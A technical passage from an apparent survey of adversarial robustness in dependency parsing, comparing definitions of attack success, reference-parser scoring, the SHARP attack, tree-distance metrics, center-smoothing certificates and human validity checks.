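### Reference parsers in place of annotators

On this view, an attack succeeds when F(x') ≠ T(x'), as in the error-region definition. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022) state the same condition in *SHARP*, having found that small edits change the correct output far more often in parsing than in sentiment classification. Because T(x') is usually unknown, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls this definition "typically not measurable" and adopts the corrupted-instance definition instead.

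Han and colleagues replace T(x') with the output of two reference parsers, B and C. They argue that a tree is likely to be correct if two accurate parsers of different design both return it. In their experiments, F is the biaffine parser, B is the stack-pointer parser, and C is BiST (Kiperwasser and Goldberg, 2016). All three were trained on the Penn Treebank.

All three parsers analyse x' itself, so their trees cover the same words and the attack can change the sentence's length. In one example from Han and colleagues, "But fund managers say they're ready" becomes "But investors say they're interested", which is one word shorter.

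### Scoring disagreement

Write F, B and C for the trees that the three parsers return for x'. The criterion of Han and colleagues is

s(x') = f(B, C) − f(F, B) − f(F, C),

and a higher value is supposed to mean a more adversarial sentence. They describe f as a symmetric function that measures the *difference* between two trees. The formula works only if f measures similarity. With a difference, the score would rise when the references disagree with each other and fall when F disagrees with them, which is the opposite of what they ask for in the text.

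Zhang and colleagues write the same idea with an explicit similarity:

r(x') = sim(B, C) + [1 − sim(F, B)] + [1 − sim(F, C)],

where sim lies between 0 and 1 and can be the share of words that have the same head in both trees. If f is this similarity, r is s plus 2, so the two scores rank sentences identically.

In a ten-word sentence, the references agree on nine heads, and F matches B on six heads and C on five. The score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.8. If each parser makes a different word the root of a second sentence and attaches all the other words to it, no two of the three trees agree on any head, and the score is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.0. The second sentence gets the higher score even though the references provide no agreed tree for it.

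The reason is easy to see if one splits the score by word, since r is the average of these contributions:

| Heads that the parsers give the word | Contribution to r |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 1 |
| F agrees with only one reference | 1 |
| The references agree and F differs | 3 |
| All three differ | 2 |

A word that confuses every parser gets half the bonus of a word on which only F differs from the references. Even when the references agree on the whole tree, the score exceeds 2.0 only if F differs from them on more than half of the words.

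Consensus filtering handles this by discarding cases in which the references disagree. When Han and colleagues collect sentences for adversarial training, they keep x' only if B and C return identical trees and F returns a different one. Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to training data, and their word-level success rates include only the words on which the references agree. Either rule excludes the sentence with three unrelated trees. Among sentences on which the references fully agree, r is 1 plus twice the share of words on which F differs, so r ranks these sentences correctly.

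The filter comes after the search, though, so confusing all three parsers still helps an attack while it is running, and the attack can waste computation on sentences that the filter will discard.

### Rewards instead of a bound

Han and colleagues first train their generator to reconstruct sentences from noisy versions of them. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the generator adjusts its output to earn a higher reward:

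reward = s(x') − 0.001 · PPL(x') + 100 · BERTScore(x, x').

PPL is perplexity under GPT-2. BERTScore compares the words of two sentences using their BERT vectors and is close to 1 when the sentences mean the same thing.

Under these weights, a rise of 100 points in perplexity lowers the reward by 0.1, and a fall of 0.01 in BERTScore lowers it by 1. If f is a share between 0 and 1, then s lies between −1 and 1, and a fall of 0.02 in BERTScore cancels the largest possible gain from fooling the parser. Zhang and colleagues measured an average BERTScore of 0.80 for the generated sentences, so with f on that scale, an unedited copy of x would usually receive a higher reward than a successful attack. Either f was on a larger scale, such as the number of matching heads, or the trained generator fell far short of the highest reward it could have received.

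Zhang and colleagues dispense with the generator and search directly for a sentence that maximises

r(x') · BERTScore(x, x') / PPL(x').

Their attack, SHARP, starts from x and makes up to 50 manipulations. Each one replaces, inserts or deletes a word, and RoBERTa supplies the 50 most probable words for the position. Early steps mostly use Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse sentence to avoid getting stuck. Later steps use beam search, which here keeps the two best candidates. On 300 development sentences, combining the two methods produced errors on 32.8 percent of the words the references agreed on, compared with 31.7 percent for beam search alone and 10.0 percent for sampling alone.

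A quotient allows trade-offs that a fixed limit would rule out. If x has a perplexity of 150 and all three parsers agree on it, its value is 1/150, or 0.0067. An edit that raises r to 1.8, lowers BERTScore to 0.92 and raises perplexity to 240 has a slightly higher value, 0.0069. If that edit replaced a single word, it would not be allowed under Wang and colleagues' limit, which is a rise in perplexity of at most 20 per replacement. An edit that fools none of the parsers but lowers perplexity to 70, with a BERTScore of 0.95, has a value of about 0.0136, higher than both the original sentence and the first edit.

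Zhang and colleagues removed one term at a time on the 300 development sentences, and the results show this competition between fluency and errors.

| Objective | Perplexity | BERTScore | Errors where references agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 188.01 | 0.92 | 32.8% |
| Without fluency | 672.54 | 0.92 | 41.2% |
| Without meaning | 220.35 | 0.91 | 33.0% |
| Without r | 67.00 | 0.93 | 3.0% |

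Removing the meaning term hardly affects BERTScore. The limits on the search probably do more than that term to keep x' close to x.

Neither objective has a counterpart to σ(x', x) ≤ ε. The attacker is limited to 50 manipulations, but these are enough to rewrite an ordinary sentence completely. The missing bound matters under the error-region definition, for which Diochnos and colleagues define risk at a given radius as the probability that a randomly drawn x has a misclassified input within that distance. At radius zero, this is the ordinary error rate. With no limit on the radius, it is 100 percent for any parser that makes even one mistake, because the attacker can replace every x with the same misparsed sentence.

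Zhang and colleagues include the meaning term to prevent that, and they call such output a "zombie". A penalty discourages distant sentences but sets no limit on how distant they can be. An evaluator could restore the bound by computing BERTScore and perplexity for each x' after the attack and rejecting sentences beyond a stated limit. The averages alone do not show how many successful attacks would pass this filter.

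### How often the attacks succeeded

Both groups had people annotate the parser's errors on 50 of the perturbed sentences. The figures below include mistakes that F would also have made on the unedited sentences.

| Attack | Reported by | Words, by references | Sentences, by references | Words, by people | Sentences, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Han and colleagues | 11.5% | 67.4% | 10.8% | 64% |
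| Generator | Han and colleagues | 24.1% | 89.0% | 18.3% | 72% |
| Zheng and colleagues' black-box attack | Zhang and colleagues | 2.8% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 42% |
| Generator | Zhang and colleagues | 5.6% | 53.8% | 23.8% | 70% |
| SHARP | Zhang and colleagues | 32.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 93% |

SHARP is clearly the strongest of these attacks by either measure. The smaller differences are less certain, because a rate of 72 percent from 50 sentences has a sampling error of about 12 points either way. Rates can also change between evaluations. The generator's human word-level rate was 18.3 percent in one and 23.8 percent in another. The human checks by Han and colleagues were not fully independent of the references, because the annotators could see the trees that B and C had produced.

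SHARP's sentences have lower perplexity than the substitutions of Zheng and colleagues, but annotators found them less fluent. SHARP's output averaged a perplexity of 157.41, close to the unedited test set's 156.02, while the substitutions averaged 281.99. Annotators rated the substitutions higher for both fluency (4.57 to 4.21 out of 5) and preserving meaning (4.07 to 3.65). A strict limit on the number of replaced words seems to have kept sentences more fluent and closer in meaning than a reward for low perplexity did.

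### Why one attack has two success rates

The reference-based rates for the generator are 24.1 percent of words and 89.0 percent of sentences in the earlier paper, but 5.6 and 53.8 percent in the later one. The papers share three authors, and an appendix by Zhang and colleagues gives the main reason for the difference. The earlier calculation counted every word on which the three parsers did not all agree. The later one takes only the words on which B and C agree and counts how often F differs.

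In the earlier paper, F differs from B on 13.9 percent of words and from C on 19.2 percent, and the three parsers do not all agree on 24.1 percent. F therefore agrees with B but not C on 10.2 percent of words (24.1 − 13.9), agrees with C but not B on 4.9 percent (24.1 − 19.2), and differs from both on 9.0 percent.

Only those 9.0 points can include errors against a consensus. If all of them were such errors, the new rate would be 9.0 / (75.9 + 9.0), or 10.6 percent. If the references agree with each other on half of them, the rate is 4.5 / (75.9 + 4.5), or 5.6 percent, which is what Zhang and colleagues report. Most of the original 24.1 percent therefore came from words on which one reference supported F.

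Part of the discrepancy remains unexplained. The sentence-level rate against the stack-pointer parser alone does not depend on how consensus is defined, yet it falls from 87.4 percent in the earlier paper to 78.4 percent in the later one. The appendix also gives SHARP a rate of 37.6 percent under the old calculation, but 38.7 percent for disagreement with BiST alone. These figures cannot both be right, because whenever F and BiST disagree on a word, the three parsers do not all agree on it.

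The new calculation matches the error-region definition better, but it can miss many errors. The annotators found that F misparsed about a fifth of the words in the generator's sentences, several times the consensus rate. The consensus rate leaves out words on which the references disagree, and those words are likely to be hard for F as well.

### How independent are the reference parsers?

Agreement between B and C is good evidence only if they rarely make the same mistake. When they do, comparing F with their consensus counts an error against F if F is right, and misses F's error if F makes the same mistake. A mistake shared only by B and C raises r as much as a mistake by F, so a search that maximises r may favour sentences that B and C both get wrong. Even a perfect parser would then appear to have adversarial examples, although it has none under the error-region definition.

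Han and colleagues tested how the choice of reference parsers affects the attack. When the references were two biaffine parsers trained from different random seeds, people found errors on 11.4 percent of words. The figure was 13.6 percent with two stack-pointer parsers and 18.3 percent with one stack-pointer parser and BiST.

Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of two reference parsers by taking the words that at least one parser got wrong and calculating the share that only one got wrong. In their example, two parsers of different design were both wrong on 83 words, one alone was wrong on 26, and the other alone was wrong on 116, which gives a diversity of 142/225 = 0.631. Two copies of one design with different seeds scored 0.285. The more diverse pair led to a success rate of 12.9 percent of words, compared with 5.2 percent for the copies.

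Even the diverse pair's errors were far from independent. Of the 109 words that the more accurate parser got wrong, the other parser also got 83 wrong, or 76 percent. The filter would remove any word that the two parsers got wrong in different ways, so at most 76 percent of those 109 errors became a false consensus.

Wang and colleagues ran the stack-pointer parser and several others on the sentences built to attack the biaffine parser with GloVe. The results suggest where better independence might come from.

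| Parser tested on the same sentences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The parser under attack | 55.3% |
| Same design and vectors, another random seed | 45.0% |
| Stack-pointer parser with GloVe | 40.3% |
| Biaffine parser with ELMo | 27.7% |
| Biaffine parser with ELECTRA | 27.2% |
| Biaffine parser with RoBERTa | 25.2% |

Switching to a different parsing method lowers the transfer rate by less than five points compared with changing only the seed. With ELECTRA vectors the order is reversed, and the attack transfers on 40.2 percent of sentences to the stack-pointer parser but on 34.8 percent to a parser with another seed. Changing the word vectors makes a much larger difference. The greater robustness of the newer vectors does not fully explain this, since sentences built against the RoBERTa version succeed only 25.5 percent of the time against the GloVe version, which is the easiest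 of the four to attack directly.

These rates are only a rough guide to false consensus. Wang and colleagues count any fall in LAS against the old gold tree as a successful attack, so two parsers can both "fail" on a sentence while making different mistakes, or because the edit changed the correct tree and both parsers followed the change. Still, the pattern suggests choosing reference parsers with different word vectors. Han and colleagues chose theirs mainly by parser design, and their listed settings show that at least two of the three used the same kind of pre-trained vectors.

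A parser's design may matter even less with newer word vectors. Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, compared graph-based parsers with parsers that build trees step by step. Older parsers of the two types had been about equally accurate but made clearly different errors. With vectors from ELMo or BERT, the two types became almost equivalent in accuracy and in the kinds of errors they made, across 13 languages.

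Parsers based on large language models could provide more accurate references, but their errors may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer to benchmark questions, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of them. These rates may not hold for parsing, because a word in a long sentence has many more possible wrong heads than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers. Still, they make it risky to replace annotation with a larger panel of reference parsers.

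### Training on the references' trees

For adversarial training, the trees on which B and C agree can serve as labels for the attacked sentences, so there is no need to assume that y still applies. Han and colleagues added 2,000 sentences labeled this way to the training set, and UAS on the unedited test set rose from 95.42 to 95.63 percent. Averaged over five retrainings, UAS was about 0.08 points higher than when they added ordinary news sentences on which B and C agreed. This difference was small but statistically significant.

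Robustness hardly improved. In the human check, the share of misparsed sentences fell from 72 to 70 percent, a difference of one sentence out of 50. Han and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for this change, but a one-sentence difference cannot support that much confidence.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the parser using about 8,000 sentences. UAS rose from 95.37 to 95.53 percent. A new SHARP attack on the retrained parser caused errors on 28.0 percent of the words on which the references agreed, down from 32.8 percent. When they built the training sentences without the meaning term, UAS was 94.57 percent, so the term matters for training even though it barely changes the average BERTScore.

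They also looked through SHARP's output for patterns that a person could check. The parser attached "Santa" to "actually" in "What is Santa actually worth?", a variant of a question about Santa Fe. This error suggested that unusual names in questions were a weakness. They put 100 first names and surnames into the question "What does [name] like?", and the parser made a mistake every time. Adding "globally" after a percent sign in 100 treebank sentences caused mistakes in about half of them. For the name question, an annotator can draw the correct tree once and use it for all 100 versions, without a reference parser.

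## Third view: measure how far the output moves

The definitions used so far compare F(x') with a correct tree, which comes either from a treebank or from reference parsers. A third definition compares F(x') only with F(x), and an attack succeeds if the output has moved by more than a stated amount. It needs a distance d between trees and two bounds. A perturbed sentence x' is adversarial if

σ(x', x) ≤ ε₁ and d(F(x), F(x')) > ε₂.

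### Two bounds and no correct tree

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives a general version of this definition. An adversarial input x' must belong to a set of admissible inputs, lie no further than α from x, and change the model's behaviour by at least β. The last condition can be written as L(f(x), f(x')) ≥ β, where L measures the difference between two outputs. An attacker can fix β and look for the smallest α, or fix α and look for the largest β. For a parser, the first search finds the fewest word replacements that change, say, three heads, and the second finds the most heads that two replacements can change.

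In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) aim to guarantee that d(f(x), f(x')) ≤ ε₂ for every x' within ε₁ of x. An adversarial example is then an x' within ε₁ of x whose output f(x') is more than ε₂ from f(x).

If ε₂ is zero, any change to the tree is enough, which gives the prediction-change definition. Dreossi and colleagues write this case as f(x') ≠ f(x) and treat it as the ordinary untargeted attack. If ε₂ is larger, small changes don't count.

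The definition does not use T(x) or T(x'), so an evaluator can apply it to any text, annotated or not. Parsing researchers had this idea well before the recent attacks. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Parser Robustness*, Bigert, Sjöbergh and colleagues tested five parsers on noisy Swedish text without annotated resources, using only an estimate of each parser's accuracy.

### A distance between trees

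Write h_T(i) for the head of word i in the tree T, with 0 for the root. The simplest distance between two trees over the same n words is the number of words whose heads differ:

d(T, U) = number of words i with h_T(i) ≠ h_U(i).

If T were the gold tree, the UAS of U would be 1 − d(T, U)/n. Here are three possible trees for "She ate pasta with cheese".

| Word | Head in T | Head in U | Head in V |
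|---|---|---|---|
| She | ate | ate | ate |
| ate | none (root) | none (root) | none (root) |
| pasta | ate | ate | ate |
| with | cheese | cheese | ate |
| cheese | pasta | ate | with |

T and U differ only in the head of "cheese", so d(T, U) = 1. V differs from both T and U in the heads of "with" and "cheese", so d(T, V) = d(U, V) = 2. If a parser returns T for the original sentence and V after a one-word replacement, the attack succeeds with ε₂ = 1 and fails with ε₂ = 2.

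This d is a metric. It is never negative, it is zero exactly when the trees are identical, and it is the same in both directions. The remaining requirement is the triangle inequality, d(T, V) ≤ d(T, U) + d(U, V). Take any word whose head differs between T and V. Its head in U cannot equal both, so the word adds at least 1 to d(T, U) or to d(U, V). Every word that counts on the left therefore counts at least once on the right. ∎

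Moving the root changes the output by a distance of at least 2, because the old root gains a head and the new root loses one. A guarantee with ε₂ = 1 therefore also ensures that the root stays the same.

The distance ignores labels, so two trees with the same heads and different labels have distance zero. Even with ε₂ = 0, an attack that only changed a label from subject to object would not count. An evaluator who cares about labels can count a word as changed when either its head or its label differs, which gives a metric on labelled trees and corresponds to LAS.

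### When the sentence changes length

This distance doesn't work when the attacker inserts or deletes a word. Suppose the attacker changes "She ate pasta with cheese" to "She really ate pasta with cheese", and the parser gets both sentences right. None of the original words has a new head. But the insertion moves "ate" from position 2 to position 3 and shifts every later word by one. A position-by-position comparison therefore finds different head numbers at all five original positions, and the sixth position has no counterpart in the original sentence.

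Measuring the distance between inputs doesn't have this problem. The Levenshtein distance is the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, and the 2026 review *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* points out that it is a proper metric. Measuring the distance between outputs requires a word alignment that pairs each surviving word with its counterpart, so that "position 2" in one tree and "position 3" in the other count as the same head. The alignment also needs a rule for words that have no partner and for the arcs that touch them.

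In *An Evaluation of Parser Robustness for Ungrammatical Sentences*, Hashemi and Hwa (2016) had to solve this problem for text with real mistakes. They took 10,000 sentences by learners of English and 10,000 machine translations, each with a human correction, and compared the trees that the same parser produced for the faulty and corrected versions. To align the words, they used the learner corpus's record of every correction and, for the translations, a tool that finds the edits between two sentences. They then computed precision and recall, leaving out every arc that touches an unmatched word.

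In one example, a learner wrote "I appreciate all about this", which was corrected to "I appreciate all this". The tree for the faulty sentence has five arcs, counting the one to the root. Three of them touch the extra word "about", and the other two also occur in the tree for the corrected sentence, so precision is 2/(5 − 3) = 1. The corrected sentence has four arcs and no unmatched words, so recall is 2/4. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 67 percent.

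The rule for unmatched words can also make the distance violate the triangle inequality. Suppose tree A, over the four words of the corrected sentence, attaches "all" to "this" and "this" to "appreciate", while tree C attaches "this" to "all" and "all" to "appreciate". They differ in two heads, so their distance is 2. Let tree B, over the five-word sentence, attach both "all" and "this" to "about", and otherwise agree with A and C. If the rule skips every word whose head has no partner, B is at distance 0 from both A and C, which violates the inequality. If the rule counts such a word as changed, all three distances are 2 and the inequality holds in this case.

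For parsers trained on the Penn Treebank, Hashemi and Hwa report F1 scores of 92.80 to 93.72 percent on the learners' sentences and 73.15 to 77.79 percent on the translations. The spacing of the errors also mattered. On translations with exactly three errors, the parser Yara scored 91.5 percent when at least six words separated the errors and 79.1 percent when at most one did. A bound ε₁ that only counts edited words treats these two cases as equal.

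Their results also show that stability differs from accuracy, so a stability score means little without an accuracy score next to it. When they trained the parsers on 717 annotated tweets, the Malt parser got only 77.48 percent on other tweets, yet its robustness score on the learners' sentences was 94.36 percent, the highest of any parser they tested. The two figures come from different texts, so the gap between them should be interpreted with caution. A clearer, extreme case is a program that makes the last word the root and attaches every other word to the word after it. It always returns the same tree for a given sentence length, so no word replacement can change its output. It therefore has no adversarial examples under the two-bound definition, but it is useless as a parser.

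### Center smoothing and its guarantee

A search for adversarial examples can fail because the search was poor. Kumar and Goldstein instead prove a bound on the movement, but for a modified version of the model. Their method, center smoothing, turns a model f into a smoothed model f̄ in three steps:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to the input x many times, and run f on each noisy copy.
2. Find the smallest ball in the output space that holds at least half of the outputs.
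3. Return the centre of that ball as f̄(x).

Suppose the parser outputs the three trees from the table on five noisy copies: T three times, U once and V once. A ball of radius 0 around T already holds three of the five outputs, so the method returns T. If the parser instead outputs T twice, U twice and V once, no tree makes up half of the outputs. A ball of radius 1 around either T or U holds four of them, so the method returns one of those two trees.

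The guarantee is as follows. Let R be a radius such that, for every x' with ‖x' − x‖₂ ≤ ε₁, more than half of the outputs on noisy copies of x' lie within R of f̄(x). Then

d(f̄(x), f̄(x')) ≤ 2R for every such x'.

To prove it, fix an x' and let r' be the radius of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs for x'. Its centre is f̄(x'). The ball of radius R around f̄(x) holds more than half of the same outputs. The two shares add up to more than one, so the balls have some output z in common. By the triangle inequality,

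d(f̄(x), f̄(x')) ≤ d(f̄(x), z) + d(z, f̄(x')) ≤ R + r'.

The ball of radius R is itself a ball that holds at least half of the outputs for x', and r' is the radius of the smallest one, so r' ≤ R. The distance is therefore at most 2R. ∎ (The printed proof has x in place of x' in the last step, which looks like a slip.)

The proof uses only symmetry and the triangle inequality. It would work for the tree distance above even if the trees had labels that the distance ignores, but it would fail for the alignment rule that skips words.

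Gaussian noise makes it possible to find the theorem's R without trying every x'. If a set of outputs has probability p at x, and the noise has standard deviation σ₀, then the set has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε₁/σ₀) at any x' within ε₁, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To guarantee that the ball contains more than half of the outputs at x', it must contain more than Φ(ε₁/σ₀) of them at x. This threshold is about 84 percent when ε₁ equals σ₀ and about 98 percent when ε₁ is twice σ₀. Kumar and Goldstein add a small margin for sampling error, and their certificates hold with 99 percent confidence.

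Finding the smallest ball exactly takes a lot of computation for some metrics, so in practice the method returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. Any two outputs in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so centring the ball on a sampled output at most doubles its radius, and the guarantee weakens from 2R to 3R. For a parser, returning a sampled output would also guarantee a valid tree, whereas voting on each word's head separately could produce a cycle.

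The factor of three matters for short sentences. With R = 2, the certificate guarantees that at most six heads move. This gives some assurance for a 20-word sentence, but a five-word sentence has only five heads, so the bound allows all of them to move.

Kumar and Goldstein applied the method to a face detector, which draws a box around a face. With ε₁ at twice the noise level, the median certificate guaranteed at least 80 percent overlap between the box for the original image and the box for any allowed perturbation. They used 10,000 noisy copies for each certificate. They also certified an image generator and several image-reconstruction models.

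### From noisy pixels to replaced words

There seems to be no published application of center smoothing to dependency parsing. The number of changed heads is a metric as long as the sentence keeps its length, so the method can handle the parser's output. The obstacle is that the guarantee covers inputs within a Euclidean ball, while replacing a word substitutes one discrete vocabulary entry for another.

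One could add the noise to the word vectors instead. The ball would then have to reach the vectors of the replacement words. If an attacker replaces k words and each new vector lies at distance D from the old one, the perturbation has length D√k. The noise has to grow with that length, because certifying a perturbation twice as long as the noise level already requires 98 percent of the noisy parses to lie close together. Most points in the ball would also not be the vector of any word, so the certificate would mostly cover inputs that no sentence can produce.

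The other option is to replace the Gaussian noise with random edits to the words. Kumar and Goldstein say that their method does not depend critically on the Euclidean ball or on Gaussian noise, but another bound would have to replace the Gaussian one. Such bounds exist for text classifiers. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) substitutes words at random, *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) masks them, and *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes them. Random deletion would bring back the alignment problem, since the sampled trees would have different numbers of words.

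Masking keeps the sentence length the same. It hides a random selection of words, and the parser parses what is left. When the replaced word is hidden, the parser receives the same input for x' as for x and returns the same tree. No other draw is certain to give the same tree for both. For the 2R proof to work, more than half of all draws must both hide the replaced word and give a tree within R of the centre. So the method has to hide more than half of the words on average, even against a single replacement. A film review may well still sound positive with half of its words missing, but a parser that sees less than half of a sentence has to guess most of the attachments. The sampled trees would probably scatter widely, making R too large to be useful.

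### Weighing both sides of a translation

Machine translation faces a similar problem, since a changed sentence may deserve a changed translation. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, deal with it by weighing the damage to the input against the damage to the output. Let M be the translation system, y a human reference translation of x, and s a similarity between 0 and 1. The relative loss in output quality is

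d_tgt = [s(y, M(x)) − s(y, M(x'))] / s(y, M(x)),

or 0 if the translation has not become worse. The attack succeeds if

s(x, x') + d_tgt > 1.

Since 1 − s(x, x') is the share of the source meaning that the edit destroyed, the condition holds when the translation lost a larger share of its quality. For example, if an edit destroys 10 percent of the meaning, the translation must lose more than 10 percent of its quality.

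They compared three attacks that each replaced three words per sentence. They measured similarity with chrF, which compares short character sequences and agreed better with human ratings than the two other scores they tried. These are the results for one French–English system, on a scale where the sum has to exceed 100.

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Relative loss in translation | Sum |
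|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| One of the ten nearest words in vector space | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| A misspelling with swapped letters | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translation most, but on average it damaged the source slightly more than the translation. Only the misspellings passed the test consistently across systems and languages. The 2023 study *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* looked for the same balance between source and output and found generally low success rates.

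Unlike the two-bound definition, this criterion requires a correct answer, the reference y. It also allows a larger change in the source's meaning if the translation loses more quality, whereas the two-bound definition sets a separate limit on each. For example, an edit that destroys 60 percent of the source meaning passes if the translation loses 61 percent of its quality, though a fixed ε₁ would normally rule that edit out.

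For parsing, one would also have to replace the source similarity, because an edit can change the meaning without changing the tree. The term s(x, x') would have to measure how similar the two correct trees are, which nobody knows.

Michel and colleagues trained the French–English system only on perturbed sentences, each paired with its original reference translation. With unrestricted replacements, its chrF score on normal sentences fell from 55.67 to 53.39. With misspellings, it barely changed, at 55.60. They think the drop came from references that no longer fitted the changed sentences. Reusing a gold parse tree after an edit that changes the syntax carries the same risk.

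### Structured outputs with a stable correct answer

Attacks on image and speech systems suggest that these difficulties don't arise from a parser returning a whole structure instead of a label. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked systems that transcribe speech, locate a person's joints in a photograph, or assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. These outputs also have many parts and can be slightly or completely wrong.

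Their attack looks for the x' that maximises ℓ(f(x'), y) subject to ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ℓ is the field's usual error measure, such as the share of wrong words. Like the number of changed heads, such a measure changes in jumps, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. They therefore maximise a smooth substitute, which is ℓ times the probability that a standard normal random number exceeds the margin by which the correct output outscores the predicted one. After 100 steps, the attack reduced the share of joints that a joint detector placed correctly from 89.4 percent to 0.57 percent. The same attack with the usual training loss reduced it only to 24.12 percent.

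In this formula, y is the correct answer for the original input, which causes no problem here because y is also correct for the altered input. Faint noise does not move the kerb in a street scene, so the correct segmentation stays the same. For speech, Cisse and colleagues tested this with listeners, who could tell the altered recordings from the originals only 53.73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. At that noise level, the attack raised the word error rate from 12 to 46.5 percent. Since the listeners did little better than guess, the correct transcript had not changed, and the added errors were the system's mistakes.

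In parsing, an edit can make the correct tree uncertain because the input is discrete. Even the smallest possible edit is often noticeable to a reader and can carry syntactic information. Misspellings are probably the closest thing text has to pixel noise. A reader of "Puorquoi faire cela ?", an altered sentence from Michel and colleagues, still recovers the intended word and so the intended tree.

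### When the correct tree moves too

The main objection to measuring movement is that a good parser should change its tree when the correct tree changes. When "I am a writer" becomes "I fire a writer", three of the four correct heads change under the usual annotation scheme. With ε₂ = 2, this change counts as an adversarial example for a parser that gets both sentences right, but not for one that keeps the old tree and gets three heads wrong.

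Defenders of the definition can reply that the problem is the choice of perturbations. Dreossi and colleagues keep the set of admissible inputs separate from the distance bound, and they mention attacks that allow only meaningful changes, such as changing an image's brightness. For a parser, the admissible set could contain only sentences produced by edits that preserve the structure, such as replacing one first name with another.

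The triangle inequality shows what this restriction buys. For any x and x' of equal length,

d(F(x), F(x')) ≤ d(F(x), T(x)) + d(T(x), T(x')) + d(T(x'), F(x')).

The first and last terms on the right are the numbers of wrong heads in the two parses. If the edit preserves the structure, the middle term is zero. A parser that changes four heads must then have made at least four mistakes across the two sentences, and we don't need either correct tree to know this. The inequality doesn't show which sentence the parser got wrong, and a parser whose output doesn't change may be repeating a mistake.

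The definition can also allow for some legitimate changes in the output. If no admissible edit changes more than τ correct heads, then setting ε₂ to τ ensures that every success still exposes at least one mistake. However, a larger ε₂ makes the definition less sensitive. To tolerate the change from "am" to "fire", ε₂ would have to be 3, so in a four-word sentence only a change to every head would count.

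The reply brings back a judgement about correct trees, but an easier one. Somebody has to know that two sentences have the same structure, but not what that structure is. Most readers can see that replacing "Maria" with "Anna" changes no attachments, even if they have never drawn a dependency tree. The corrupted-instance definition requires the same judgement and a gold tree as well.

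## Does a small edit leave the correct tree unchanged?

The first view holds only if the correct tree stays the same after nearly every edit an attack makes, while the second assumes that the tree often changes. Researchers have checked this directly only a few times. They reported that the correct tree was unchanged for 20 to 85 percent of the edited sentences, and the range is wide mostly because the sentences came from very different attacks.

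### What the human judges found

Zheng and colleagues randomly sampled 100 edited sentences from each of their two settings, black-box and white-box. Three postgraduate students, each with at least three years of parsing research experience, compared the edited sentences with the originals and decided by majority vote whether the syntactic structure had changed. They judged it unchanged in 75 percent of the black-box examples and 80 percent of the white-box examples.

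Any two judges agreed on 84 to 93 percent of the black-box sentences and 82 to 90 percent of the white-box ones. Judges can often agree by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each said "unchanged" for a random 80 percent of sentences would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The kappa coefficient allows for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. It averaged 0.67 for the black-box sentences and only 0.54 for the white-box ones, so even trained people who could see the original often disagreed.

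In one published white-box example, the attack replaced "available" with "last" in "officials were not available for comment on the downgrade". One could say that "last" takes the place of "available" in the tree and leaves the tree unchanged, or that "not last for comment" isn't English and has no correct tree.

Wang and colleagues also had three postgraduates judge 100 sentences by majority vote. They report that 85 percent kept their structure, but give no kappa. They took the 75 percent for the older attack from Zheng and colleagues' paper instead of judging those sentences again, so the two figures come from different judges. Even if both panels were equally strict, with samples of 100 the 95 percent interval for the ten-point difference would be roughly −1 to 21 points. The newer attack probably preserves more trees, but these figures are weak evidence of that. The evidence on fluency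 is better, because the same annotators compared both attacks' versions of 100 sentences and preferred the newer attack's version for 80.

Neither group had the judges draw a tree for the new sentence, and asking whether a structure is "still the same" may nudge people towards yes. *Syntactic Language Change in English and German* (2024) raises a similar worry that a parser's tree may influence the annotators who correct it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses a better design for classifiers, in which participants label both original and altered texts, and a drop in their accuracy indicates invalid examples. For parsing, annotators could draw trees for a shuffled mix of edited and unedited sentences. Their disagreements on the unedited ones would show how much to expect without any attack. No check of this kind seems to have been published for parser attacks, and the newer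 human studies are all about classifiers.

### Why another study found 80 percent of trees changed

Zhang and colleagues attacked the biaffine parser and a sentiment classifier by replacing the same proportion of words for both, then asked annotators for the correct outputs for the edited sentences. The correct output had changed in about 80 percent of the parsing examples but only about 20 percent of the sentiment examples. The paper does not give the number of sentences.

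This is consistent with the other judges finding 75 to 85 percent of trees unchanged. Zhang and colleagues made their parsing examples with the fast gradient sign method and mention no syntactic filters. Without such filters, an attack can replace "am" with "fire". The other two groups required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and protected several classes of words from replacement. Unrestricted replacement therefore seems to change the correct tree often, and filters seem to prevent many of these changes, but not all.

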